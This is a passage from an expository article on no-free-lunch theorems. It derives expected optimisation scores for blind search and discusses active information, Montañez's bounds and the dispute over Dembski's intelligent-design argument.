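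When the condition fails, the proof guarantees only that some performance measure distinguishes some pair of optimisers. That measure might not matter to anyone, and the difference could be tiny. Igel and Toussaint describe this result as the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. However, they also argue that problem classes met in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

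### Performance as a match between optimiser and problems

If P(f) is the probability that f is the objective function, the probability that optimiser a produces trace t in m evaluations is

P(t | m, a) = ∑ P(t | f, m, a) P(f).

Wolpert and Macready interpret this sum geometrically, as the inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per function. The inner product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. One list describes how the optimiser behaves on each function, regardless of how likely that function is. The other gives the functions' probabilities, which don't depend on the optimiser.

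The same calculation works for any event that depends on the trace, such as finding a 1 within two evaluations in the four-point example. For each optimiser, write 1 next to every function on which it succeeds and 0 next to the others. The fixed-order and adaptive optimisers both have twelve 1s and four 0s, though not in the same places. Their chances of success depend on how these entries line up with the probabilities:

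| Probabilities of the functions | Fixed order | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 for each function | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 for 0001 and 1/2 for 0011 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 for 0100 and 1/2 for 0110 | 1 | 0 |

A list of sixteen numbers can also be drawn as an arrow in a sixteen-dimensional space. The arrow for the uniform prior lies along the diagonal, where all the coordinates are equal. Every deterministic optimiser has twelve 1s in its list, so its arrow has length √12 and makes an angle of 30 degrees with the diagonal. The optimisers' arrows therefore lie on a cone around the uniform prior, all equally close to it. A different prior usually lies off the diagonal and closer to some of these arrows than to others. The best optimiser for that prior is the one whose arrow has the largest inner product with it.

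This explains how algorithms can do well in practice without contradicting the theorem. Wolpert and Macready suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms that match the instances researchers care about, even though they left the distribution of those instances implicit. Starting from an explicit distribution is harder. They say that it is often difficult to find a plausible distribution for the problems at hand, and also difficult to derive the best algorithm from it.

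### The uniform prior and real problems

Wolpert regards the uniform prior as a tool for proving results about other distributions and for comparing algorithms without assuming any distribution. He stresses that it is not meant to describe real problems, so the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not an objection to the theorems.

He also denies that this fact gives anyone a reason to prefer a particular algorithm. In the four-point example, someone who knows only that some functions are more probable than others can't tell whether to favour the adaptive optimiser or the fixed order without knowing which functions those are. Wolpert and Macready likewise say that structure helps only if the designer knows what it is and builds it into the algorithm. If the workshop knows that thrust varies smoothly with blade width but still tests its designs in catalogue order, the theorem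 doesn't guarantee that it will beat blind search.

Wolpert supports this with a further theorem, which averages over all possible priors instead of all possible functions. Every optimiser again performs equally well on average, so one that does better than another on some priors must do worse on others. But averaging evenly over all priors gives every function the same average probability, which amounts to assuming the uniform prior again. Someone with good reason to think that smooth functions are more common than jagged ones would not weight all priors equally, so the theorem gives them no reason to avoid a hill-climber.

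Such reasons often come from past results, and Wolpert argues that relying on past results also requires an assumption. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design a search algorithm for every problem they receive. Suppose Smith's algorithms have won most of the time so far. If all possibilities count equally, there are as many in which Jones starts winning as there are in which Smith keeps winning. Expecting Smith to keep winning therefore requires an assumption about how future problems relate to past ones. Wolpert notes that scientists rely on such an assumption whenever they judge a method by its results on new data, and that nobody disputes it, although it is hard to express mathematically.

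## Calculating the expected score when no free lunch holds

When no free lunch holds, every non-repeating optimiser has the same distribution of scores, so calculating it for one optimiser gives it for all of them. Wolpert and Macready use this to find the fraction of objective functions on which an algorithm produces a given collection of values. They replace the algorithm, however complicated, with one that visits the points in a fixed order, which makes the counting easy. They don't calculate optimisation power, but their theorem and elementary probability are enough to derive it.

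The easiest optimiser to analyse picks m of the N points at random, without repeats. Suppose for now that all N values are different, so the points rank from 1 (the best) to N. The workshop that found an old list of thrusts without the designs' names was in this position.

### The expected rank of the best point

Line up all N points in order of rank. The N − m unvisited points fall into m + 1 gaps: one ahead of the best visited point, one behind the worst, and one between each pair of neighbours. Since the optimiser chose at random, no gap tends to be larger than any other, and each contains (N − m)/(m + 1) points on average. The rank of the best visited point is one more than the number of points ahead of it, so

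expected rank = 1 + (N − m)/(m + 1) = (N + 1)/(m + 1).

After three tests, the workshop's best design has an expected rank of 9/4 = 2.25 in a catalogue of eight and 81/4 = 20.25 in a catalogue of eighty. The rank grows almost in proportion to the space. Optimisation power depends on the rank divided by N, and

expected fraction at least as good = (N + 1)/(N(m + 1)).

The expected score is 0.281 for eight designs and 0.253 for eighty, and it approaches 1/(m + 1) = 0.25 as the catalogue grows. The number of designs, N, affects the score only through the factor (N + 1)/N, which is close to 1 unless the space is small.

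The same fraction applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n answers to a prompt and a scoring function selects the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the selected answer scores higher than one further answer with probability n/(n + 1). The remaining 1/(n + 1) is the average share of possible answers that score higher than the selected one.

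A small fraction can still leave many better points in a large space. Park and Choi (2001), in *Search Space Reduction in Ordinal Optimization for Performance Evaluation of DEDS*, point out that a solution in the top 1% of a space of 10¹⁰ can be 10⁸ places from the best, which they say can be very bad. By the formula for the expected rank, the best point found after 99 evaluations in a space of that size has an expected fraction of 1% and an expected rank of about 10⁸. N therefore still matters to someone who cares about the rank itself or about how good the very best point is.

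### Converting the fraction to bits

For three tests among eight designs, the expected fraction is 0.281, which corresponds to 1.83 bits. The expected score is higher than this because it averages the negative logarithms of the individual fractions, rather than taking the negative logarithm of the average fraction.

There are 56 ways to choose three designs from eight. The best of the three has rank r if the workshop tests that design and two of the 8 − r designs that rank below it. Counting the pairs gives the following probabilities:

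| Rank of the best design tested | Probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21/56 | 3 |
| 2 | 15/56 | 2 |
| 3 | 10/56 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 6/56 | 1 |
| 5 | 3/56 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 1/56 | 0.42 |

With these probabilities, the expected score is 2.06 bits.

There is a simpler formula when N is much larger than m. In a very large space, the fraction of points at least as good as a randomly chosen one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected score builds up one evaluation at a time:

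1. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, −log₂ u has an average of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. A single evaluation therefore scores 1.44 bits on average.
2. After m − 1 evaluations, the expected fraction of points better than the best so far is 1/m. This fraction is also the chance that the next point will be better, so evaluation number m produces a new best with probability 1/m.
3. A new best is equally likely to fall anywhere in the fraction of the space that was better than the old one. It therefore multiplies the old fraction by a random number between 0 and 1, which adds 1.44 bits on average, as in the first step.
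4. Evaluation number m therefore adds an average of 1.44/m bits.

Adding up these contributions gives

expected score = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / ln 2 = H_m / ln 2 bits,

where H_m, the m-th harmonic number, stands for the sum in brackets. For large m, H_m is close to ln m + 0.577, so the expected score is about log₂ m + 0.83. Doubling the number of evaluations adds about one bit.

N does not appear in this formula. For three evaluations, the expected score approaches its limit quickly as the space grows:

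| Size of the space | Expected score after three evaluations |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.06 bits |
| 80 | 2.53 bits |
| 800 | 2.63 bits |
| Very large | 2.64 bits |

The score is lower in small spaces because no run can score more than log₂ N bits. That limit is 3 bits for eight designs and 9.64 bits for 800.

After 1,000 evaluations, the expected score is about 10.8 bits in any very large space, whether it has a million points or a billion billion. In a space of 10,000 points, where the optimiser evaluates a tenth of them, the expected score is still 10.6 bits. It is lowest, at log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, when the space has exactly 1,000 points, because the optimiser then evaluates all of them and is certain to find the best. In general, when all the values are different, the expected score after m evaluations lies between log₂ m and H_m/ln 2, whatever the size of the space.

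Adding 72 designs to the workshop's catalogue could move a score of 2 bits to anything between 0.11 and 5.32 bits. But if no free lunch holds for both catalogues, the average score after three tests rises by only 0.47 bits, from 2.06 to 2.53. Testing only old designs doesn't change this average, because a new design is just as likely as an old one to hold any given rank.

The formula also helps clarify a phrase that Armstrong questioned in *How to measure optimisation power*. He quoted a wiki entry that assigned 19.9 bits to a one-in-a-million solution, meaning one that would take "a million random tries" to match, and asked what that phrase meant. In a very large space, a million is the average number of tries needed to find a solution that good. But someone who makes exactly a million tries has only a 63% chance of finding one, and their expected score is 20.8 bits. The expected score is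 higher than 19.9 bits because some searches find much rarer solutions.

### The spread of single runs

Single runs vary widely around the expected score. In a very large space, the standard deviation after m evaluations is the square root of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m², divided by ln 2. It is 1.44 bits for one evaluation and 1.68 for three, and it levels off at about 1.85 bits. More evaluations raise the expected score but don't make single runs more consistent.

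Devroye and Krzyzak (2002), in *Random Search Under Additive Noise*, describe the distribution behind this spread. After m random evaluations, the fraction of the space at least as good as the best point found is approximately E/m, where E is an exponential random variable with mean 1, so it exceeds any positive number x with probability e⁻ˣ. The result holds for every objective function without ties, smooth or jagged, a universality they call "both appealing and limiting".

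Under this distribution, the median score for 1,000 evaluations is 10.5 bits, and 90% of runs score between 8.4 and 14.3 bits. The range extends further above the median than below it because one unusually good point is enough to score 14.3 bits, while a score below 8.4 bits requires all 1,000 points to miss the best 0.3% of the space.

### The chance of reaching a given standard

Wolpert and Macready calculated a related benchmark, the probability that the best value found is still short of some threshold. Suppose a share q of the possible values fall short. Averaged over all objective functions, the probability that m evaluations all fall short is

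qᵐ.

Readings run from 0 to 9, so under the uniform prior each test has a 90% chance of giving a reading below 9. The chance that none of three tests gives a 9 is therefore 0.9³ = 72.9%, and the chance that at least one does is 27.1%. The average best reading from three tests is 6.975. These figures are the same whether there are eight designs or a billion, because under the uniform prior each new reading is an independent draw from the ten digits.

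If the number of possible values is very large, the best value found is, on average, 1/(m + 1) of the way from the best possible value to the worst. This is the same fraction as before, but of the possible values rather than the points in the search space. Wolpert and Macready use it as a minimum standard. They say it is hard to claim that an algorithm suits the function unless its best value improves faster than this.

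Their second benchmark applies random search to one particular function. Now let q be the share of points in the space whose values fall short of the threshold. Each failure removes one such point from those that remain, so the probability that m evaluations all fail is

(qN/N) × ((qN − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((qN − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)).

If a workshop wants a design from the top quarter of its catalogue, the probability that three tests all miss is 0.357 with eight designs and 0.417 with eighty. In a very large catalogue, it approaches 0.75³ = 0.422. Wolpert and Macready also calculate how quickly the effect of catalogue size shrinks. With m tests, N designs and a fraction q of designs outside the target group, the probability is below qᵐ by a proportion of about m(m − 1)(1 − q)/(2qN). Doubling N therefore roughly halves the error from ignoring catalogue size.

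English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, calculates how many evaluations a search needs to meet a given standard. If q is the share of possible values that fall short of the standard and p is the acceptable risk of failure, the number is log p / log q. About 916 evaluations give a 99.99% chance of finding a value in the top 1%, and 921,029 give the same chance of finding one in the top 0.001%. The calculation assumes a uniform prior. English also reports a version by Breeden (1994) that uses ranks instead of values and needs no prior, because a point drawn at random from any finite function is equally likely to have any rank. In that version, the top 1% and top 0.001% correspond to scores of at least 6.6 and 16.6 bits.

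In a later paper, *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (2000), English states that the probability of reaching a given quality within a given number of evaluations depends only on the quality, not on the size of the function. His example has 2³² points (about 4.3 billion), of which 99.999% are worse than the target, and an optimiser that makes a million evaluations. Only about 4.5 in 100,000 orderings of the points have no good enough point among the first million.

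The figure is correct, since 0.99999 to the power of a million is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. But English describes the target as a one-in-ten-thousand value, whereas his numbers are for a one-in-100,000 value. With the easier target, the failure rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The size of the space also matters as little as he suggests. By Wolpert and Macready's formula, ignoring N changes the failure rate by about 0.1% of its value. In a space of only ten million points, the million evaluations would cover a tenth of it, and the failure rate would drop to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

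English also argues, without assuming any probabilities for the functions, that almost every individual function is easy to optimise in this sense. If a function's values are written as a string of bits, fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be compressed by more than k bits. Almost all functions are therefore close to incompressible, and English explains that a function without structure has nothing to guide a search or to hide good points from it. When a short program searches a nearly incompressible function, the trace it produces is also close to incompressible. About half the values it sees must then be in the better half of the possible values, about a quarter in the best quarter, and so on, because any large imbalance could be used to compress the trace.

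This argument covers almost all functions but may leave out most of the ones that people optimise. In notes he later added to the 1996 paper, English observes that almost no function has a program much shorter than a table of all its values. Unless the space is small, a program for a typical function is therefore too large to be physically plausible.

### Choosing when to stop

The expected score does not depend on N if the optimiser fixes the number of evaluations in advance. An optimiser can also keep going until it has covered a certain share of the space, or until it finds a point that is good enough. The following table gives the expected scores for three such rules:

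| When the optimiser stops | 1,000 points | 1 million points | 1 billion points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 evaluations | 7.28 | 7.48 | 7.48 |
| After evaluating 10% of the space | 7.28 | 17.24 | 27.21 |
| On finding one of ten points tied for best | 6.64 | 16.61 | 26.58 |

An optimiser that evaluates 10% of the space finds a point with an expected rank of about 10, whatever the size of the space. The rank divided by N therefore shrinks as N grows, and each doubling of the space adds about one bit to the score. Exhaustive search, the extreme case, scores exactly log₂ N. But the number of evaluations also grows with N, so searching 10% of a billion points takes 100 million evaluations.

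For an optimiser that stops at the first acceptable point, Igel and Toussaint give the expected number of evaluations. If n of the N points are acceptable, it is

(N + 1)/(n + 1).

The proof can use gaps again, with the points lined up in the order the optimiser visits them. The n acceptable points divide the N − n others into n + 1 gaps of equal expected size, and the optimiser evaluates every point in the first gap and then the acceptable point that follows it. A workshop that will accept either of the two best designs out of eight needs 9/3 = 3 tests on average. With ten acceptable points, the optimiser in the table needs 91 evaluations on average in a space of 1,000 and about 91 million in a space of a billion.

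In every cell of the table, the score is within one bit of the base-2 logarithm of the average number of evaluations. N affects the score by changing how long the optimiser searches, and this effect disappears if the number of acceptable points grows with the space. If one point in a hundred is acceptable and all the acceptable points tie for best, the optimiser needs about 100 evaluations and scores 6.64 bits, whether the space has a million points or a billion.

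With a single acceptable point, the expected number of evaluations is (N + 1)/2, about half the space. Assuming that simple functions are more probable than complicated ones breaks the no-free-lunch condition, but it doesn't necessarily stop this number from growing in proportion to the space. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) examines a prior of this kind, in which a function is more probable if a shorter program can compute it. For any optimiser that a computer can run, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the space, because a short program can simulate the optimiser and construct a function on which it does as badly as possible. The program's length increases with the complexity of the optimiser but hardly at all with the size of the space, so the bad function keeps a fixed share of the probability.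 An optimiser may still gain from such a prior, but only by a constant factor.

Someone who stops at the first acceptable point can estimate its score without knowing N or n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) considers drawing answers from a language model until one is acceptable. Let w be the probability that a single draw is acceptable, and let K be the number of failures before the first success. With H₀ = 0, the expected value of the harmonic number H_K is exactly −ln w. H_K / ln 2 is therefore an unbiased estimate of −log₂ w, which is the score when all acceptable answers count as equally good.

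For example, if a quarter of the draws are acceptable, the true score is 2 bits. A first success on draw one gives an estimate of 0 bits, on draw two 1.44 bits, and on draw four 2.64 bits. These estimates average 2 bits over many searches, though any single estimate can be far off. The calculation assumes that draws are independent and have the same chance of success each time. For a search that never repeats a draw, this assumption is a good approximation only if the search covers a small part of the space.

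### Functions with a single good point

The no-free-lunch condition alone does not make the score independent of N. The condition also holds for functions on which one point has the value 1 and all others have the value 0, as long as the good point is equally likely to be anywhere. English called these "needle in a haystack" functions.

An optimiser that makes m evaluations finds the good point with probability m/N. If it succeeds, no other point is as good and it scores log₂ N bits. If it fails, its best value is 0. Every point in the space is at least that good, so it scores 0 bits. Its expected score is therefore

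(m/N) log₂ N.

For 32 evaluations, the expected score is 0.31 bits in a space of 1,024 points and 0.0006 bits in a space of 2²⁰ (about a million) points. The optimisers are still equally good, but their expected score is lower in the larger space. If every point had a different value, the expected scores would be 5.8 and 5.9 bits.

The same functions are very easy to minimise. An optimiser looking for a 0 finds one on its first evaluation, or on its second if the first hits the single 1. English noted that the hardest distribution for maximisers is therefore the easiest for minimisers. With 1,024 points, finding a 0 scores only 0.0014 bits because almost every point is at least as good.

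The expected score for finding the 1 depends on N because the larger space has a smaller share of good points, one in a million instead of one in 1,024. Suppose the larger space had the same share as the smaller one, with 1,024 good points out of 2²⁰. The chance that 32 evaluations find one of them is then 3.08%, compared with 3.13% in the smaller space. In both spaces, success is worth 10 bits and the expected score is 0.31 bits.

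The expected score doesn't depend on the size of the space only if each level of quality keeps the same share of the points as the space grows. When all the values are different, this condition holds automatically, because the score uses only ranks and the best 1% of points always make up 1% of the space. With ties, this has to be checked. Even when the shares stay fixed, ties can lower the score and limit how far it rises with m.

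That limit is low for the workshop's readings, which run from 0 to 9. Under the uniform prior, about a tenth of the designs in a very large catalogue read 9 and tie for best. Three tests have an expected score of 2.03 bits, compared with 2.64 if all values were distinct. A thousand tests will almost certainly find a 9, but that scores only log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, compared with an expected 10.8 for distinct values. A tank that recorded thrust as a 32-bit number would have about 4.3 billion possible readings. Ties would then make almost no difference to a thousand tests, and the expected score would again be about 10.8 bits.

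## Separating an optimiser's skill from the number of points it tried

Suppose one workshop tests 100 propellers and another tests 1,000, both from a very large catalogue for which no free lunch holds. Their expected scores are 7.5 and 10.8 bits, and the whole difference comes from the extra 900 tests. Hiring a better engineer to choose the designs would change neither figure, because all optimisers that test the same number of points, m, have the same expected score. The expected score therefore depends on m and not on skill.

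The remedy is to subtract what blind search would be expected to score on the same function with the same number of evaluations:

score above blind search = optimisation power − expected optimisation power of blind search with the same m.

An optimiser's skill can be separated from the number of points it tried, m, by subtracting the average score of a blind search that tries m different points. If all the values are different and the space is much larger than m, that average is about H_m / ln 2 bits, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. Under no free lunch, the remaining score averages zero for every optimiser that never tries the same point twice.

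A single run can still score above zero by luck. In a very large space without ties, a blind search with many evaluations exceeds its own expected score by b bits or more with probability about 0.56 × 2⁻ᵇ. This probability is 1.7% for 5 bits and 0.05% for 10 bits, so a lead of one or two bits on one run is weak evidence of skill.

### Counting the ones in a string

Let the search space be all strings of twenty bits, and let the objective function count the ones. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings, and the best is the one with twenty ones. An optimiser starts from any string, evaluates it, and then flips each bit once, keeping the flip if the count goes up and undoing it if it goes down. After 21 evaluations it has found the best string. No other string is as good, so the optimiser scores 20 bits.

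The formula for distinct values gives blind search with 21 evaluations an expected score of 5.3 bits. The true figure is about 4.5 bits because many strings have the same number of ones. The best string that blind search finds has about fourteen ones on average.

| | 20-bit strings | 40-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the space | about a million | about a trillion |
| Evaluations | 21 | 41 |
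| Score from flipping each bit | 20 | 40 |
| Expected score of blind search, ignoring ties | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Expected score of blind search, with ties | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Score above blind search, with ties | 15.5 | 34.4 |

Here the score does grow with the space. Twenty more evaluations add about one bit to the score of blind search and twenty bits to the score of the optimiser that flips bits. The difference arises because changing a given bit from 0 to 1 always changes the count by one in the same direction, whatever the other bits are. Each flip therefore settles one bit and halves the number of strings that could still be the best. Blind search would need about half a million evaluations, on average, to find the best of the 20-bit strings.

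Shuffling the values at random among the strings removes this advantage. The optimiser never repeats a point, because each string it tests differs from all earlier ones in the bit just flipped. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies, and the optimiser's expected score drops to 4.5 bits, the same as for blind search.

Scoring well above blind search doesn't show that an optimiser learned anything during the search. A program that immediately prints twenty ones also scores 20 bits, with a single evaluation. To distinguish it from the flipping procedure, one could choose a hidden string at random and have the objective function count the bits that match it. The flipping procedure would still score 20 bits every time, while the program that prints twenty ones would do no better, on average, than a single random guess.

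### Endogenous and active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks developed a similar correction for searches with a fixed target, meaning a set of points that count as success. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, write p for the probability that blind search hits the target and q for the probability that the search under study hits it. For a single random draw, p is the number of points in the target divided by N. They then define

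endogenous information = −log₂ p,

exogenous information = −log₂ q,

active information = log₂(q / p) = endogenous information − exogenous information.

Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, observes that these quantities are logarithms of probabilities under new names. Endogenous information equals the count-based score if the target consists of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Active information is the part of the difficulty that the search overcomes. It is zero for a search that does no better than blind search, and it equals the endogenous information for a search certain to succeed.

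Dembski and Marks illustrate this with a grid of sixteen squares, one of which is the target. Blind search has a 1 in 16 chance, so the endogenous information is 4 bits. The searcher has two pieces of advice, one to pick from the four squares on the right and the other to pick from the bottom twelve, and follows each with probability 1/2. If the target is in the bottom right corner, both pieces of advice include it, and

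q = ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1/12 = 1/6.

The active information is log₂(16/6) = 1.41 bits. If the target is in the bottom left corner, the first piece of advice leads away from it, so q is 1/24 and the active information is −0.59 bits.

The active-information method treats the whole sequence of distinct points tried in a search as one draw from a larger space of sequences. With one acceptable point among N and m evaluations, the probability p that blind search succeeds becomes m/N. The flipping procedure on 20-bit strings is certain to succeed within 21 evaluations, so its active information is log₂(2²⁰/21) = 15.6 bits, almost the same as its score above blind search. Comparing it with a single draw would give 20 bits, of which 4.4 would reflect only the number of evaluations.

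Comparing search times is another way to evaluate an optimiser. The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) gives the figures for Weasel, a toy program in which the biologist Richard Dawkins evolved a line of Shakespeare from random letters. Random typing needs about 10⁴⁰ tries, while one version of the program needs about 728, a difference of about 124 bits.

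These corrections account for m but not for N. Suppose two of the workshop's eight designs are acceptable, and the engineer picks one of them half the time. The endogenous information is 2 bits and the active information is 1 bit. Then the catalogue gains 72 designs so obviously bad that the engineer never considers them. The engineer still succeeds half the time, but a random draw now succeeds only once in forty. Endogenous information rises to 5.32 bits and active information to 4.32 bits. Both increase by 3.32 bits, as the count-based score did with the same padding.

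The engineer's margin over blind search has the same weakness. Padding a shared catalogue doesn't change the difference between the scores of two fixed results, but blind search wastes some of its tests on the padding, so its results get worse while the engineer's do not.

The extra bits reflect the engineer's real ability to recognise bad designs. If the engineer couldn't recognise them, and q also fell by a factor of ten, the active information would stay at 1 bit. But whoever defines the space can make the engineer's active information as large as they like by adding obviously bad designs.

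### How rare favourable functions are

Dembski and Marks prove that active information cannot be positive on average when every part of the space is equally likely to be the target. Suppose a space has four equal parts, and a search lands in them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its active information is 1 bit if the target is the first part, 0 bits for the second, and −1 bit for each of the others, an average of −0.25. They conclude that such a search performs worse than blind search on average. But its average chance of success is 1/4, the same as blind search, and its average active information is negative only because they take logarithms before averaging.

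Montañez (2013), in *Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search*, considers functions that assign 1 to points in the target and 0 to all others. The paper shows that at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of these functions favour a given search by b or more bits of active information. For example, at most one in 1,024 can favour it by 10 or more bits.

The proof requires b to be at least 2 and N to be at least 19, although Montañez's numerical checks suggest that somewhat smaller values also work. It counts all 2ᴺ possible targets equally. It also measures success per evaluation, and compares the search with random draws that can repeat points. The main steps are short:

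1. No search can succeed with a probability above 1. To gain b bits, q must be at least 2ᵇ times p, so p can be at most 2⁻ᵇ.
2. The target must therefore contain at most N/2ᵇ points.
3. When b is at least 2 and N is at least 19, at most 2⁻ᵇ of all possible targets are that small.

In a search space of twenty points with b = 2, the target can have at most five points. Only 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible targets (2.1%) are that small, well under the 25% limit. In a space of 1,000 points, the share is below one in 10⁵⁶.

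None of these steps depends on how the search works. For most functions, about half of all points are acceptable, so blind search succeeds almost at once and no search can beat it by 2 bits. Montañez says that the theorem is almost obvious when read as a statement about how few targets are small, and notes that it agrees with English's finding that the typical function is easy to optimise. He also warns that the theorem does not limit the chance that another search does much better on a problem where blind search is already known to do badly.

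*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) addresses small targets directly. It fixes the number of points in the target and considers every pairing of a target with an information resource, such as an objective function, that the search can consult. At most p/q of these pairings give the search a success rate of q or more per evaluation, so a gain of b bits is still limited to 2⁻ᵇ of the cases. Montañez also proves a matching limit for the reverse situation, in which the problem is fixed and the search strategy varies.

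The case of a single acceptable point shows why. Once the resource is fixed, the search has some average probability of trying each point, and these probabilities add up to 1. At most two points can therefore have a probability of at least 1/2, however large the space is. In a space of a million points, the search can have a success rate of at least 1/2 for at most two of the million possible targets.

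Montañez's limit depends on counting every pairing of a function with a target. In the earlier example, where each function counts matches with a hidden 20-bit string, the flipping procedure visits 21 strings per function. If the target could be any string, regardless of the function, the procedure would succeed on 21 of the 2²⁰ possible targets, which is exactly the limit. But when the target is the string with the highest value, the procedure finds it on every one of these functions and gains 15.6 bits each time. It fails only on pairings in which the function leads to one string and the target is another.

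Montañez recognises this. He points out that people usually define the target as the points whose values pass some threshold, which ties it to the objective function, and that a search can exploit the connection. He proves that the average success rate per evaluation is at most

(I + D + 1) / endogenous information,

where the endogenous information is for a single draw. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the resource reveals about the target. D measures how predictable the target was beforehand and is zero if all targets of the given size are equally probable. If the endogenous information is 20 bits, D is zero and the resource reveals 4 bits, the success rate can be at most 5/20, or 25%. If the resource reveals all 20 bits, as in the hidden-string problem, the formula sets no limit.

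Montañez also says that his count answers critics who object to a uniform distribution over problems, because favourable problems are rare whatever the real distribution is. But they are rare as a share of all possible problems, and a real distribution could still put nearly all its probability on them. He concedes this when he says that an expected gain requires a distribution biased towards favourable problems.

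### The argument for intelligent design

Dembski and Marks developed active information to argue for intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of an intelligent cause. The 2010 paper lists Dembski's affiliation as the Discovery Institute, which promotes that claim. In a reply quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)* (2009), he said this research "points to information sources beyond evolution and thus, indirectly, to a designer".

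Blind search could never find a working genome among all possible DNA sequences, so, the argument goes, evolution must have a great deal of active information. According to Dembski and Marks, a search that good is itself hard to find, and looking for it only replaces the original problem with a search for a search. They prove that under a uniform distribution over searches, the difficulty of finding a good one rises exponentially with the active information required. Dembski concludes that the information must have come from outside the evolutionary process.

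An earlier version of the argument, in Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, relied on the NFL theorems and a fitness landscape, a function that gives each DNA sequence a fitness. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, Häggström (2007) works out what the uniform prior would mean for DNA. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and he remarks that no one would survive given the human mutation rate. In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and this clustering makes local search work.

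By Dembski's argument, a landscape so different from the uniform model must be the work of a designer. Häggström replies that uniform distributions "have no privileged status" as descriptions of what natural laws produce, and are only rarely good models. Clustering needs no explanation beyond the familiar observation that similar causes tend to have similar effects.

Dembski and Marks defend the uniform distribution with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which says that someone with no prior information must treat all possibilities as equally probable. Häggström replied under the title "Uniform distribution is a model assumption", according to The Panda's Thumb (*Häggström*, 2007). He had already considered a related defence in a longer version of his paper, *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005). Suppose biologists measure 1,000 widely separated pairs of neighbouring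 sequences and find that the two fitness values within each pair are nearly equal, while values from different pairs differ widely. Any scientist would conclude that the landscape is probably clustered elsewhere too. Under the uniform distribution, however, these 2,000 measurements give no information about the remaining sequences.

This is a strong objection. The principle also describes only a state of ignorance, and not knowing how a landscape arose is not evidence that it was drawn uniformly at random. A blog analysis quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) adds that scientists judge a model by how well it predicts and describes, not by its distance from uniformity.

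Another objection, from a commenter on Dembski's blog, Uncommon Descent (2009), is that every non-uniform distribution favours some set of outcomes and so has positive active information for that set. If active information always comes from intelligence, every non-uniform distribution in nature would need an intelligent source, including that of stones on a hillside, most of which end up near the bottom.

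*Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002) calls the arguments in Dembski's book "fatally informal and imprecise" because Dembski never properly specifies the quantities that the theorems require. Wolpert grants that it would be a major mystery if a biological search had outperformed all but a tiny fraction of the alternatives, but says Dembski has not shown that one did. He also objects that species change one another's fitness landscapes as they evolve, and that no-free-lunch results fail in such cases. Häggström finds this last objection unconvincing because, he says, it is easy to devise a no-free-lunch theorem for species that evolve together. He adds that such a theorem would be just as irrelevant to biology, because it would again assume an unclustered landscape.

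Dembski answered that critics had given the theorems too much weight. The theorems were only one example of his main point, displacement, which is the shifting of information from one place to another. In 2022, he still maintained that natural selection merely draws information from existing sources. More recently, in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he presented conservation of information as a law of nature comparable to the second law of thermodynamics.

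Two other critics, Felsenstein and English, accept the theorems but dispute what Dembski and his colleagues conclude from them, as they confirm in The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015). Their *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) points out that Dembski and Marks's later work with Winston Ewert counts any probability distribution over outcomes as a search. Most of these "searches" don't depend on fitness, and some favour the worst genomes. Any process that moves towards fitter neighbours is therefore already unusual by this standard, even if nobody selected it. Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness of real landscapes to ordinary physics, since long-range interactions are weak and changes at different places in the DNA often have nearly separate effects.

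Felsenstein and English's example needs to be corrected for the number of evaluations. They imagine an organism with 1,000 DNA letters that checks all 3,000 sequences one change away and moves to the fittest. After one move, its chance of having found the single fittest sequence is about 3,001 times that of a random draw, even on a landscape without structure. But it has checked 3,001 sequences, including its own, and blind search with as many evaluations would have the same chance.

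In English's simulations on unstructured landscapes, the organism typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all others. That is a score of about 12.3 bits, and blind search with 3,001 evaluations would average 12.4. Felsenstein and English are right that the organism does far better than a single random choice, but it does only about as well as the best of 3,001 random choices.

On the smoothest possible landscape, the organism can reach the fittest sequence from any starting point up to 49 changes away. There are 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ such starting points:

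| | One move, any landscape | 49 moves, smoothest landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences checked | 3,001 | at most 147,001 |
| Chance of success, relative to one random draw | 3,001 times | 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ times |
| Active information, compared with one draw | 11.6 bits | 356 bits |
| Active information, compared with equal evaluations | 0 bits | at least 339 bits |

The 339 bits measure how well a simple uphill rule suits a smooth landscape, and Dembski and his critics can agree on that arithmetic. They disagree about whether the smoothness needs a designer. The theorems cannot settle this, because they compare a search with a uniform baseline and don't explain how physical laws or fitness landscapes arise.

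## Scoring against a default distribution instead of a count of outcomes

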